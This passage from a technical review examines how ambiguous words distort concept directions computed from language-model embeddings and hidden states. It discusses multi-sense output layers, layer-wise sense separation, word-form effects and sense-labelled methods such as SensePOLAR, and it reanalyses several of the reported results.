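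Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a partial reply. They took small family trees of words from WordNet and predicted the geometry of each tree by assuming only that words closer together in the tree occur near each other more often in text. The main directions of variation should then separate the large branches first (animals from plants) and the smaller ones later (birds from fish). The rescaled unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B matched this prediction much better than the same vectors with shuffled labels. Each word has its own place in the tree, so nested lists can't explain the match, and the rescaling evidently leaves real structure in the vectors.

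Nava and Wyart also repeated the parent-and-child test. True parents gave values near zero and shuffled parents did not, both in Gemma and in artificial vectors built only from the assumed co-occurrence pattern. They conclude that the near-perpendicular steps are real, but do not necessarily exist because they are useful to the model. A value near zero still doesn't show that a concept direction is free of distortion from ambiguous words. They excluded words with more than one sense among their candidates and leave the treatment of ambiguous words to future work.

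### Several output vectors per word

The equation that no single vector can satisfy becomes easy if a word may have several. The model then computes a probability for each sense and adds them up:

P(w | x) = Σₛ exp(λ(x)·γₛ) / Z(x),

where s runs over the senses of w, and Z(x) is the sum of the exponentials for all senses of all words. Ansell, Bravo-Marquez and Pfahringer (2021), in *PolyLM*, built a language model on this formula. It learns by filling in masked words, as BERT does. About 10,000 common words have eight vectors each, and the remaining words in a vocabulary of 86,000 have one.

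Giving a word several vectors doesn't ensure that each represents a different sense, because ordinary training moves all of them towards the context whenever the word occurs, including those for senses that don't fit. Ansell and colleagues therefore added a term to PolyLM's training objective that rewards the model for assigning each occurrence clearly to one vector. Without this term, the smaller version of PolyLM scored 42.3 instead of 48.4 on a test of grouping a word's occurrences by sense.

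On that test, the larger version scored 51.6, close to the 53.6 of the best specialized system, which had six times as many parameters. On a second test, the larger version scored higher, 38.6 to 37.0. Arora and colleagues' method, which recovers senses from static embeddings, had scored 23.1 on the first test.

The paper's maps of word vectors are more relevant to concept directions. Ansell and colleagues trained the small model once with a single vector per word and once with eight, then mapped some of the vectors. With single vectors, "left" lay close to "wrong" because each resembles "right" in one of its senses, while "right" and "east" were further apart than they should be. With eight vectors, these distortions disappeared, and "left" and "right" each had a separate political sense. A two-dimensional map of 128-dimensional vectors is weak evidence about distances, but the example involves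 the same pair of words that causes problems for left⇒right.

PolyLM also deals with "-s", but differently. Before training the versions used in the tests, Ansell and colleagues ran a part-of-speech tagger and replaced each inflected word with its base form and a special token for the ending. Plural nouns and third-person verbs got different tokens, so the "-s" in "works" was already unambiguous when the model received it, provided the tagger had labeled the word correctly.

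Miao and colleagues' system, KerBS, uses the same sum over senses but distributes the vectors differently. Each word can have between one and four vectors, and during training the system moves rarely used vectors to words that it predicts badly. KerBS also replaces the inner product with a function that lets some senses cover a wider range of contexts than others. The table compares KerBS with an ordinary output layer and with a mixture of softmaxes, an earlier attempt to make the output layer more flexible.

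| Task and model | Ordinary softmax | Mixture of softmaxes | KerBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation, recurrent network (BLEU) | 25.91 | 26.45 | 27.28 |
| German–English translation, transformer (BLEU) | 29.61 | 28.54 | 30.90 |
| Language modeling, recurrent network (perplexity, lower is better) | 103.12 | 102.72 | 102.17 |

The gains in translation are respectable, but not all come from the additional senses. The recurrent network gained 1.37 points, of which 0.48 were lost when each word had only one vector and 0.49 were lost when the system used the ordinary inner product. In language modeling, the task closest to what current models do, perplexity improved by less than 1%. All these models were small. With three times as many vectors as words, each pass through the training data took twice as long.

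It is also doubtful whether the vectors in KerBS represent separate senses. "Change" got four vectors, which is reasonable for a word that can mean a transformation or small coins, but "they" also got four. Miao and colleagues attribute this to the complex meaning of pronouns. But KerBS allocates vectors according to how hard a word is to predict, and "they" is hard to predict because it can follow almost anything.

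A mixture of softmaxes would not help with contamination, even where it improves prediction, because each word still has a single output vector. The method computes several context vectors for each text, runs a softmax with each, and averages the probabilities (*Explicit Word Density Estimation for Language Modelling*, 2024). It addresses the limitation of having only one context vector, which can't be close to all the plausible next words if the vectors of other words lie between them (Chang and McCallum, 2022, *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*). *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) uses "ambiguity" to describe contexts that many different tokens could continue, not words with several senses.

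Neither Ansell and colleagues nor Miao and colleagues computed concept directions from their sense vectors. PolyLM would be well suited to this. One could take the vectors for the spatial senses of "left" and "right", subtract one from the other, and check whether "correct" still scores as high as "east". The result could then be compared with that of the single-vector version of the same model.

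## Ambiguity in context-dependent hidden states

A transformer computes a new hidden state for each occurrence of a word, so a researcher can put both words of a pair into sentences that make the intended senses clear, then subtract one word's hidden state from the other's instead of using their fixed vectors. This reduces the mixing of senses but does not eliminate it, because every hidden state starts from the word's fixed input vector, and much of what that vector represents persists through the layers.

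### From one input vector to many hidden states

*Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit built around words like "current", which occurs in texts about electricity, bank accounts and oceans. Every occurrence of "current" starts from the same vector, apart from information about position, so any difference in a later layer must come from the surrounding text.

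Attention brings the surrounding text in. In each layer, several *attention heads* compare the vector at one position with the vectors at other positions, give each of those a weight, and add up information from them accordingly. A small network called the MLP then processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to the existing vector and don't replace it, so the hidden state after layer l is

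h_l = e + u₁ + u₂ + … + u_l,

where e is the word's input vector and each u is the sum of what one layer added. For two occurrences of "current", e is the same and only the updates differ. For "right" and "left", the input vectors differ too, and their difference, unintended senses included, stays in the hidden states unless later updates happen to cancel it.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for the attention heads that separate senses in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from many stages of training. They used 504 pairs of short sentences, such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". People had rated how closely the shared word's two meanings were related in each pair. In each layer, the researchers measured the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between the two hidden states at the shared word and tested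 how well this distance predicted the ratings. In each model's best layer, it explained 15% of the variance in ratings for the smallest model (14 million parameters), 52% for a larger one (410 million), and 60% for the best one (6.9 billion). The comparable figure for human raters was 64%.

In the smallest model, two heads in the third layer gave a lot of weight to the clue ("marinated"). One of them mostly attended to the preceding word, so it missed "friendly" in "friendly sort of lamb", while the other still attended to it. Disabling these heads lowered the model's score more than disabling other heads in the same layer, by about a fifth of the original score. In the 410-million-parameter model, disabling the most promising heads had a tiny effect on average and no detectable effect in the layer that best matched the ratings. Larger models probably use many heads for this. It is also unknown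 whether the heads respond to ambiguity in particular, since they may treat an unambiguous phrase like "marinated pork" the same way.

### Clues that come too late

Most current language models process text from left to right, so a word's hidden state depends only on the word itself and the text before it. Rivière and Trott therefore had to leave out all the ambiguous verbs in their material, because the clue to the verb's meaning came after it, as in "broke the promise". *Bidirectional* models such as BERT use the text on both sides.

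A left-to-right model computes the same hidden state at "pen" in every layer for "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", because the sentences are identical up to that word. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) includes this pair in its test material, along with a pair beginning "The crane waded" and "The crane lifted". For any such pair, the distance between the two hidden states at the ambiguous word is zero.

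The clue affects the hidden states of the words that follow it, so the model can still continue the sentence about pigs sensibly. But the hidden state at "pen" contains no information about which pen it is. For word pairs, the clue therefore has to come before the word, as in "At the lights, turn right" rather than "Right is where you should turn."

### The word and the prediction that follows it

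Suppose the text is "She walked along the river bank and". The model predicts "bank" from the context vector at "river", using the unembedding vector of "bank". It then takes "bank" as input and computes hidden states at that position. The last hidden state is the context vector for the text through "bank", which the model uses to predict "and".

The hidden states at "bank" thus have to represent the word for later positions and, by the last layer, also yield a prediction of the next word. Predictions may be similar for different senses, since "and" or a full stop can follow either kind of bank, and they may vary greatly between sentences that use the same sense. A distance measured in the last layer therefore reflects the predicted next word at least as much as the meaning of "bank".

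The hidden state at the preceding word can serve as a control. "River" and "savings" already leave the model in different states, and part of that difference may carry over to "bank", as it would to any other word in the same place. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) applies such a control to a component of hidden states specific to the combination of a word and its class. A linear prediction from the state at the preceding word accounted for 8% to 21% of this component. In one family of models, trained on the BabyLM text collection, the figure reached 44% at a quarter of the depth and then fell. One could make the same prediction for "bank" and count only the part it fails to predict as evidence of a separate sense.

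### How far apart the senses are in each layer

Hidden states clustered by word sense in some of the first transformers that researchers examined. Reif, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, plotted the states for the word "die" and saw separate clusters for its different senses. Scott and colleagues recount that, in the same year, Ethayarajh found that a word's hidden states became more specific to their context in higher layers. Ethayarajh also warned that hidden states tend to lie in a narrow cone, a property known as *anisotropy*, so even unrelated words have a high cosine. A cosine of 0.8 between two uses of "bank" is therefore weak evidence that their meanings are similar if random words have a cosine of 0.75.

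Scott and colleagues found that a word's senses do not move steadily apart from the first layer to the last in three left-to-right models. For each model, they used about 160 homonyms and about 90 words with a newer, related sense, such as "mouse". They measured the cosine distance between each word's hidden states in two sentences at every layer. In a second experiment, on fewer words, they took the hidden state at the ambiguous word in one sentence, inserted it into the other sentence at the same position and layer, and continued the computation. They then counted how many of the ten most probable next words matched those of the first sentence. The table gives the results for homonyms, with mean distances for GPT-2 and median distances for the other two models.

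| Model | Distance, early layers | Middle | Late | Predictions carried over, early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 34% | 77–79% | 96–97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 28–34% | 73–78% | 95–96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 23–24% | 66–69% | 95% |

In all three models, the distance peaked in the middle layers and then shrank, although in Qwen it rose again in the last layer. Scott and colleagues also applied the unembedding vectors to the hidden states of every layer, as if each were the last, and compared the resulting next-word probabilities. These probabilities diverged more and more through the layers, and most in the late ones, where the hidden states were moving closer together. Words with related senses showed the same pattern as homonyms.

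The two results are compatible. If we scale both hidden states to the same length, we can write them as c + d and c − d, where c is their midpoint and is perpendicular to d. Their cosine distance is then

2‖d‖² / (‖c‖² + ‖d‖²).

At Qwen's middle-layer distance of 0.63, the part in which the two states differ, d, makes up about 32% of the squared length of each. At the late-layer distance of 0.42 it still makes up 21%, so the late states are far from identical. In the last layer, the log odds between two possible next words y and z change from one context to the other by 2d·(γ(y) − γ(z)), and the shared part c drops out. A short d that lines up with this difference of unembedding vectors can therefore change the prediction more than a long d that does not. The late layers may discard differences that don't help to predict the next word, but cosine distance doesn't distinguish these from the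 differences that do.

The 95% result for swaps in late layers was almost inevitable, so it is weak evidence that the late states still determine the output. No attention follows the last layer, so a swap there can only affect the prediction at the same position. The large effects in late layers imply that Scott and colleagues read the predictions at the swapped word, where the final hidden state completely determines the prediction, whatever that state represents. The middle layers are more informative. About two thirds to four fifths of the top predictions there already came from the inserted state, even though many later layers could still attend to the original sentence.

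Swapping an ambiguous word's hidden state between two contexts transfers grammar along with meaning. For example, one of the pairs contains "The big brown bear" and "She could not bear". A verb is likely after the first and an object after the second.

The distances have a similar problem, because a word's hidden states differ between sentences even when its sense is the same. As a control, Scott and colleagues used reordered sentences, comparing "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" with "cat" in "The mouse chased the cat". In the middle layers of Llama, the distance was 0.22 for these words and 0.55 for homonyms. But the reordered sentences consist of the same words, whereas the homonyms come from sentences on different subjects, so we would expect the homonyms to be farther apart even if the model did not distinguish senses. A better control is a word used in the same sense in two unrelated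 sentences.

Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, control for context by comparing uses of a word in the same sense with uses in different senses. They took 100 English homonyms with ten sentences for each of two senses, written by GPT-4o and checked by linguists. At each layer, they computed the average similarity, expressed as an angle, between same-sense uses and between different-sense uses. They corrected both averages for anisotropy by subtracting the similarity of randomly chosen words in the same sentences. Their disambiguation score is the corrected same-sense similarity minus the corrected different-sense similarity, in degrees. A model that separates contexts but not senses would score about zero.

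| Model | Text it uses | Parameters | Depth of best layer | Score there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large | both sides | 434 million | 50% | 25.3° |
| BERT-large | both sides | 340 million | 63% | 20.8° |
| RoBERTa-large | both sides | 355 million | 88% | 13.0° |
| GPT-2 | before the word | 124 million | 75% | 9.6° |
| GPT-2 XL | before the word | 1.5 billion | 100% | 15.8° |
| Llama-3.2-3B | before the word | 3 billion | 21% | 16.9° |
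| Llama-3.1-8B | before the word | 8 billion | 19% | 16.9° |
| Qwen2.5-7B | before the word | 7 billion | 29% | 14.0° |

Both studies tested Llama-3.2-3B. The best layer by Ma and colleagues' score is the sixth of 28. Scott and colleagues count that layer as early, and raw distance peaks after it. The studies used different sentences, but their different measures are also a likely reason for the mismatch. As the hidden states take in more context, the distance between uses of a word grows even when they share a sense, so raw distance keeps growing after the separation of senses has stopped improving. Marques and colleagues mention a similar result for Llama-2, where information about word meaning peaked at layers 6 to 8 of 32.

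The best layer also depends on the material. With Chinese homonyms, it moved from 19% to 75% of the depth in Llama-3.1-8B, and the scores were much lower. The models also differed when Scott and colleagues set the hidden states of a single layer to zero. In GPT-2 and Qwen, doing this in the first half of the model removed nearly all the separation in the layers above. In Llama, it never removed more than about 14%, and they could not find an architectural feature that explained the difference.

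DeBERTa, which uses text on both sides of a word, separates senses better than a Llama model many times its size. When the clue follows the homonym, as it often does in ordinary sentences, DeBERTa does better only because Llama's hidden state at the homonym cannot include later text. But using text on both sides is not enough to outperform Llama, since RoBERTa also does this and scored lower.

Nearly all the models separated senses better when one was a noun and the other a verb, as with "fly", than when both had the same part of speech. This is the most encouraging result for the "-s" problem. Context should therefore help more with "works", if it comes early enough, than with the two kinds of "bank". For English, the noun-verb advantage was usually clearest in a layer below the one with the best overall score.

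### Word form against meaning

Even if a model separated the senses of every word perfectly, the hidden states of two words could differ in ways unrelated to the intended senses. Measuring how much requires comparing the effect of sharing a word on hidden states with the effect of sharing a meaning.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, do this with a two-by-two design:

| | Same sense | Different sense |
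|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" the lender, twice | "bank" the lender and "bank" the riverside |
| Different word | a word and its synonym | two unrelated words |

The sentences come from SemCor, a collection of mostly 1960s texts in which people labeled the words with senses from WordNet. Ait Hou and Hwa chose 407 nouns and verbs, each with two clearly different senses. Only 251 of these had synonyms that appeared in enough sentences, but results for the other words were no different on the measures that don't require synonyms. The researchers tested nine models, from BERT with 110 million parameters to LLaMA-2 with 70 billion. They compared the activations of neurons inside the MLPs rather than whole hidden states, but the outputs of the attention heads showed the same pattern.

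In all nine models, two uses of one word in different senses had more similar activations than two synonyms. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the average cosine was 0.117 for the same word in different senses and 0.076 for synonyms. Ait Hou and Hwa found the same pattern when they repeated the test on three models with Wikipedia sentences for 20 nouns.

They summarize each layer by a ratio, which we can write with S for the average similarity in each condition:

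R = [S(same word, different sense) − S(different word, same sense)] / [S(same word, same sense) − S(neither)].

Suppose that sharing a word adds f to the similarity, sharing a sense adds m, and the two effects do not interact. Then R = (f − m)/(f + m), so R = 0 means that word and sense contribute equally. The word's share of the total, f/(f + m), is (1 + R)/2, which is three quarters when R = 0.5.

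| Model | R, first layer | Lowest R | R, last layer | Word's share at the lowest R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 65% |
| BERT | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 60% |
| ELECTRA | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 63% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 64% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 63% |

The word's influence declines with depth, but by this measure it remains larger than the sense's influence in every layer of every model. The decline is uneven. In LLaMA-2-13B, R fell to 0.26 at layer 10, rose back to 0.48 at layer 20 and then fell again.

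The percentages are rough. WordNet synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing, which makes the contribution of meaning look smaller than it is. Ait Hou and Hwa report that the interaction between word and sense stayed below 0.04 in all models, and they treat it as small. But in the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap between the two key conditions is only 0.041. They computed a second ratio that does not need synonyms, and it declined with depth in the same way.

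"Word form" is also a slightly misleading name for what persists. The comparison measures everything that two uses of a word share regardless of sense, including its spelling and whatever the input vector represents about its usual meanings. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the model does more than inherit this from the input, because in the left-to-right models R was slightly higher in the first layer than for the raw input vectors (0.74 against 0.71 in GPT-2). But from the next layer on, GPT-2's ratio was below that of the input vectors. The simplest explanation is that a word's input vector contains a mixture of its senses, which context gradually dilutes.

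A small minority of neurons respond very differently to the two senses of a word, fewer than 1% in the four smaller models at typical cutoffs. Ait Hou and Hwa replaced the activations of such neurons in GPT-2 with averages. Doing this to neurons tuned to one sense made sentences with that sense slightly harder for the model to predict (perplexity rose by 0.55 for one sense and 2.62 for the other) and barely affected sentences with the other sense. Doing it to neurons that respond alike to both senses had little effect on either. A classifier could tell the senses apart with 91% accuracy from the selective neurons and 69% from randomly chosen ones, so ordinary neurons also contain some information about sense.

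The same mixing appears in *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. Depending on the model and layer, 18% to 36% of the features active for an ambiguous word fired about equally strongly for both senses. Making the dictionary four times as large barely changed these figures for GPT-2, so size alone does not help separate senses. Some of these shared features may respond to something other than the word's form, though. One fired alike for both senses of 232 different words and was active on 47.5% of all inputs, so it is too general to identify any particular word. A feature for nouns should also fire for both senses of "bank".

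### Removing the word from the vector

If a word's own contribution to the hidden state lay in a few dimensions, one could delete those dimensions and keep the sense. For each of 62 words, Ait Hou and Hwa subtracted the average activation for its synonyms from the average activation for the word. They then removed the first 10, 20 or 50 principal components of these differences from all activations. The table gives the gap between "same word, different sense" and "different word, same sense", averaged over layers.

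| Dimensions removed | Gap, GPT-2 | R, GPT-2 | Gap, Pythia-1B | R, Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.65 | 0.097 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.087 | 0.52 | 0.062 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.047 | 0.41 | 0.033 | 0.29 |
| 50 | −0.028 | below 0 | −0.032 | below 0 |

With 20 dimensions removed, less than 1% of the total, the gap shrank by about 60% in GPT-2 and 66% in Pythia. Ait Hou and Hwa report that the gap shrank by 37–51%, but those figures are the fall in R. With 50 removed, synonyms became more alike than two senses of the same word. They also write that the removal made synonyms less similar and the two senses of a word more similar, which would have widened the gap. Reversing the signs of these two changes makes the numbers match the table much better.

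The small share of dimensions removed makes the result look more impressive than it is. Sixty-two difference vectors span at most 62 dimensions, however large the space. Removing 50 of these deletes nearly all of the average difference between the 62 words and their synonyms, so the method would almost guarantee that the gap closes for those words. A convincing test would use one set of words to find the dimensions and another to measure the gap.

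Using this on concept directions could also remove part of the concept, because a word and its synonym can differ in formality, in part of their meaning or in the kinds of people they usually describe. If some pairs differ in gender, for example, removing their main differences could remove part of a gender direction.

### Subtracting hidden states

To compare designs for word pairs, we can write the hidden state of a word w in a context x as a rough sum,

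h(w, x) = f_w + s_(w,x) + k_x,

where f_w is what all uses of the word share, s is the sense selected by the context, and k_x is what the context would contribute with any word. If both words follow the same text, k_x cancels:

h(a, x) − h(b, x) = (f_a − f_b) + (s_a − s_b).

The second bracket is the difference a researcher wants. The first is the difference between the two words themselves, and it remains even if the context fully determines both senses.

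This matters especially for pairs, as a calculation with the figures for Pythia-12B shows. Suppose the parts f and s have squared lengths in the ratio 64 to 36, f_a and f_b are perpendicular, and s_a and s_b have a cosine of 0.7, since the words of a good pair mean similar things. The wanted difference, s_a − s_b, makes up only 14% of the squared length of the whole difference, and the cosine between the two is 0.38. Averaging over ten pairs with unrelated word parts raises the cosine to 0.79, and averaging over thirty raises it to 0.91. These estimates are too low for a pair like ("king", "queen"), because "queen" is female in most of its senses, so f_a − f_b also points partly towards the concept. For ("left", "right"), part of f_a − f_b points towards "correct".

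Of these studies, only *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* by Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) subtracts the hidden states of word pairs. They ran analogy tests on Llama-2-7B, putting the same phrase before every word in a test. For example, they put "She travelled to" before each place name and checked whether "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" came closest to "Beijing". Accuracy was 47% with raw hidden states and 80% when they first multiplied the states by a matrix that combines the output weights of 80 attention heads known to copy word meanings from earlier in a text. Much of what interferes with the subtraction in a raw hidden state is therefore information that these heads don't copy.

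The shared phrase also affected accuracy. For currencies, Feucht and colleagues used "You will have to pay in", and accuracy was much lower without it, probably because a word like "real" is not recognizable as money on its own. The phrase mattered less for unambiguous words, and accuracy for common capitals and adjectives of nationality was slightly higher without one.

For grammatical tests, Feucht and colleagues used the phrase "Here is a random word in English:", which doesn't indicate which sense of a word is meant. Noun plurals worked with both the meaning heads and a second set of heads that copy the literal token. Third-person verb pairs such as ("search", "searches") worked only with the second set. Feucht and colleagues suggest that this is because the verb ending concerns agreement, not meaning. But "searches" could equally be a noun after this phrase, so the test cannot rule out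 that ambiguity contributed to the result.

For this concept, the two requirements on the context conflict. "She often" makes "works" a verb, but "work" can't follow it in a normal sentence. One option is to use "She often works" and "They often work", but their difference also includes "she" minus "they". The other is to use one neutral phrase for both words, which leaves the noun senses in. Varying the subjects on both sides would make the first option safer, as long as each kind of subject appears in both singular and plural form in otherwise similar sentences. The difference would still include the subject's grammatical number.

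Another design measures the hidden state at a later token that both texts share. Both texts in Park and colleagues' pair about the monarch of England end in a comma. If one subtracts the hidden states at the comma, f cancels exactly, and so does any ambiguity of the comma itself. For left⇒right, one could compare "At the lights, turn right and then" with the same text containing "left", and read the state at "then". The difference reflects what the model has carried forward from the changed word. This may include the literal word, since some attention heads copy tokens, but the unintended senses have had several layers and a clear context in which to fade. The drawback is that the measured state now also reflects everything else the changed word implies about how the text continues.

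Evidence from left-to-right models gives reasons to avoid taking hidden states from the first and last layers. The input vector dominates the first layers, and the last layers prepare the prediction of the next word. The choice among the layers in between is less clear. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to identify the input token from its hidden state. The classifiers were least accurate about halfway through the model. Accuracy partly recovered in later layers, then fell again near the end. Using the middle layers may therefore reduce the influence of word forms, but vectors from those layers also did badly on several tests of sentence meaning.

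Rizwan and colleagues also compared the hidden states of each sentence with those of a paraphrase and those of a sentence that shared most of its words but meant something else. In every layer, the original was sometimes closer to the sentence with a different meaning than to the paraphrase. Even models trained specifically to measure similarity of meaning had trouble when only an attribute or a relation had changed.

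For Llama and Qwen models, it is reasonable to start with layers between about a fifth and two thirds of the depth, and for GPT-2, with somewhat later layers. Testing the ambiguous words on the list is a safer way to choose, and it needs only a few sentences per sense. The researcher would use sentences in which every clue to the sense comes before the word, compute Ma and colleagues' score in each layer, and choose a layer where the score is high. Agreement among the difference vectors is no better a guide here than it is with static embeddings.

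## Concept directions built from sense-labelled examples

The most direct remedy for an ambiguous word is to choose its sense before computing the direction. For left⇒right, a researcher collects sentences in which "right" refers to a side, runs them through a model, and averages the hidden states at "right". They do the same for "left", then subtract the "left" average from the "right" average.

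In the rough sum used earlier for hidden states (f for what all uses of a word share, s for the sense, k for the context), the average over m sentences is

f_w + s_w + (1/m) Σᵢ k_xᵢ.

Labelling the examples by sense keeps the unintended senses out of s_w, but f_w still reflects them. Because "left" and "right" now come from different sentences, the context terms no longer cancel in the subtraction and only shrink as m grows.

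### SensePOLAR

Engler and colleagues applied this recipe on a large scale to BERT-base, which has 12 layers and 768 dimensions. Their method, SensePOLAR, has five steps:

1. Take pairs of opposite senses from WordNet, such as "left" and "right" as directions. WordNet has over 6,000 such pairs, and 1,763 of them come with example sentences for both senses.
2. Run each example sentence through BERT and take the hidden state at the word, averaging over the pieces if the tokenizer splits it.
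3. Average the hidden states for each sense.
4. Subtract one average from the other in each pair, which gives 1,763 directions a₁, a₂, and so on.
5. Write any new hidden state x as a weighted sum of these directions, x = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + …, and read pᵢ as the score of x on scale i.

The last step is a change of basis. Since there are more directions than dimensions, many sets of scores satisfy the equation, and the method uses the one with the smallest sum of squares. To interpret the scores, Engler and colleagues also subtract the average score across all words.

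The main example is the pair "black" and "white", which has separate scales for ethnicity and color. On the ethnicity scale, the positions of celebrities and nationalities mostly matched their ethnicities, while "coal" and "snow" scored close to neutral. On the color scale, "coal" and "snow" had clearly different scores.

The neutral score for "coal" is weaker evidence of a clean direction than it looks, because the change of basis can hide contamination. Suppose there were only two scales, a color direction k of length one and an ethnicity direction e = e* + 0.8k, which includes a lot of color. If the hidden state of "coal" were exactly k, its only possible scores would be 1 for color and 0 for ethnicity. But its inner product with e would still be 0.8, and anyone who used e by itself, for example to steer a model, would get color too. With 1,763 overlapping scales, the cancellation is less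 complete, but each score still depends on all the other scales.

Another of their examples uses the word "right" in three contexts. The table shows how three scales rank among all the scales by the size of their scores.

| Scale | "he went to the right" | "his argument is right" | "film rights" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "left"–"right" (direction) | 1st | 38th | 32nd |
| "wrong"–"right" (correctness) | 44th | 1st | 291st |
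| "wrong"–"right" (lawfulness) | 55th | 27th | 9th |

Engler and colleagues take this as evidence that the scales capture the individual senses precisely. The correct scale comes first in two of the three cases. But an argument has no left or right side, so the directional scale should rank at random among the 1,763, around 880th on average. It came 38th, in the top 2 or 3 percent. The likely reason is f_w, since every use of "right" shares something with the hidden states used to make the scale. This residue appears in the example meant to show that the senses are separate, though three phrases are too few to measure it.

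### What the survey and the task scores test

In the main survey, participants saw 15 common words, each in a short context. For each word, they were shown the five scales with the largest scores and five chosen at random from the lower half of the ranking. Three people per word picked the five of these ten scales that described it best. They picked the highest-scoring scale 87.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They picked both of the top two 55.8% of the time according to the paper's table (the text gives about 65%), compared with 22% by chance.

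A second survey used hand-picked words with two common senses. Participants saw a word's ten top scales, but not the sentence it appeared in, and had to say which sense the sentence used. They identified the right sense for about 95% of the examples, although they agreed with one another only about 78% of the time. Those figures are consistent if the 95% is the accuracy of a majority vote among three people, each of whom was right about 87% of the time.

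So the scales give words sensible scores, and those scores change with the sense. Neither survey included scales built from the same words without sense labels, so they can't show what the labels added. Much of the second survey's success could come from the hidden states it scored, which already differ between senses.

The task results are even weaker evidence of purity. When Engler and colleagues replaced BERT's vectors with the 1,763 scores and retrained the layers on top, results on two question-answering tests changed by less than 0.2 points. On the nine tasks of GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the changes ranged from a tiny gain to a loss of 4.9 points, which occurred on the task of judging how similar two sentences are. For GLUE they converted only the vector of the special marker that BERT uses to classify a whole text, so the GLUE results did not test whether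 the scores capture the sense of any single word.

Scores close to the original are what we should expect from almost any set of directions. If the 1,763 directions span the space, x = Σ pᵢaᵢ holds exactly and no information is lost. For a linear classifier with weights w,

w·x = Σᵢ pᵢ (w·aᵢ),

so a classifier with the weights w·aᵢ on the scores gives the same output as the original on x. This would also be true of 1,763 random directions, or of directions full of unintended senses. The losses on some tasks probably come from retraining with little data, as the larger ones tend to be on tasks with small training sets.

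### Agreement before and after labeling

A direct test would compute the differences for the same word pairs twice, once from all uses of each word and once from only the uses in the intended sense, and compare how well they agree. No published study seems to have done this with sense labels.

*Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* (Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman, 2022) comes closest to building concept directions from sense-labelled examples. Lucy et al. built 723 scales from WordNet adjectives, with about ten adjectives at each end. For each adjective, they collected up to 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, hid the adjective, and had BERT predict it. They dropped sentences in which the adjective's antonyms were more probable than its synonyms and kept the 100 in which the synonyms were most probable. This should favor sentences that use the intended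 sense, although no person labelled any of them.

To measure a scale's consistency, they left out one adjective at a time, built the scale from the others, and computed the cosine between the scale and the left-out adjective. They counted the cosine as positive if the adjective fell on its own side of the scale. A scale was consistent if the average cosine was not negative at either end.

| Vectors | Average consistency | Consistent scales |
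|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.101 | 503 |
| BERT, random sentences | 0.084 | 393 |
| BERT, selected sentences | 0.101 | 436 |
| BERT, random sentences, standardized | 0.111 | 468 |
| BERT, selected sentences, standardized | 0.133 | 512 |

Selecting sentences raised consistency by about a fifth, with or without standardization (rescaling each dimension to the same mean and spread). Standardization alone raised it more. With random sentences and no rescaling, BERT did worse than GloVe, so moving from static embeddings to hidden states is not an improvement by itself. Three annotators who judged how well each method described occupations also preferred the scales in the last row.

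But the selection also removes sentences in which either antonym would fit, such as "The soup was hot", and this could raise consistency even for words with a single sense. The scales for "left" and "right" remained among the least consistent for both GloVe and BERT, as did other scales for spatial directions. One of GloVe's least consistent scales was for "east" and "west", which are hardly ambiguous, so ambiguity can't be the main problem there. Lucy and colleagues suspect that such concepts are hard to learn from text alone. In terms of the earlier decomposition, the intended senses are so alike that u, half their difference, is very short.

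Analogy tests provide some indirect comparisons. *Sense representations for Portuguese* (2021) found that sense2vec, which gives a word a separate vector for each part of speech, outperformed ordinary word vectors. It beat word2vec on relations including noun plurals and plural verbs, for which part of speech matters most. *A Mixture Model for Learning Multi-Sense Word Embeddings* (2017) reports 69.7% accuracy for its model, which uses unlabeled topics as senses, compared with 68.6% for skip-gram.

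Such comparisons can favor sense vectors unfairly. *Real Multi-Sense or Pseudo Multi-Sense* (2017) counts an answer as correct if any combination of the four words' senses solves the analogy. With three senses per word, that allows 81 attempts per question. Analogy accuracy also depends on more than the difference vector. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016) reports that reversing a question changed accuracy substantially, although the reversed question uses the same difference vector with the opposite sign.

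Iacobacci, Pilehvar and Navigli (2015), in *SensEmbed*, came close to the direct test. They used a program to label the senses in Wikipedia, trained word2vec on about a billion labeled words, and compared the differences between sense vectors across word pairs. For each pair, they chose the two senses whose vectors were closest. They report consistent gains from using sense vectors instead of word vectors, but their method also drew on a large semantic network, so the gains can't be attributed to the labels alone. Choosing the closest senses also doesn't determine which concept a pair is meant to represent. In ("work", "works"), for example, the two noun senses are close to each other, and so are the two verb senses.

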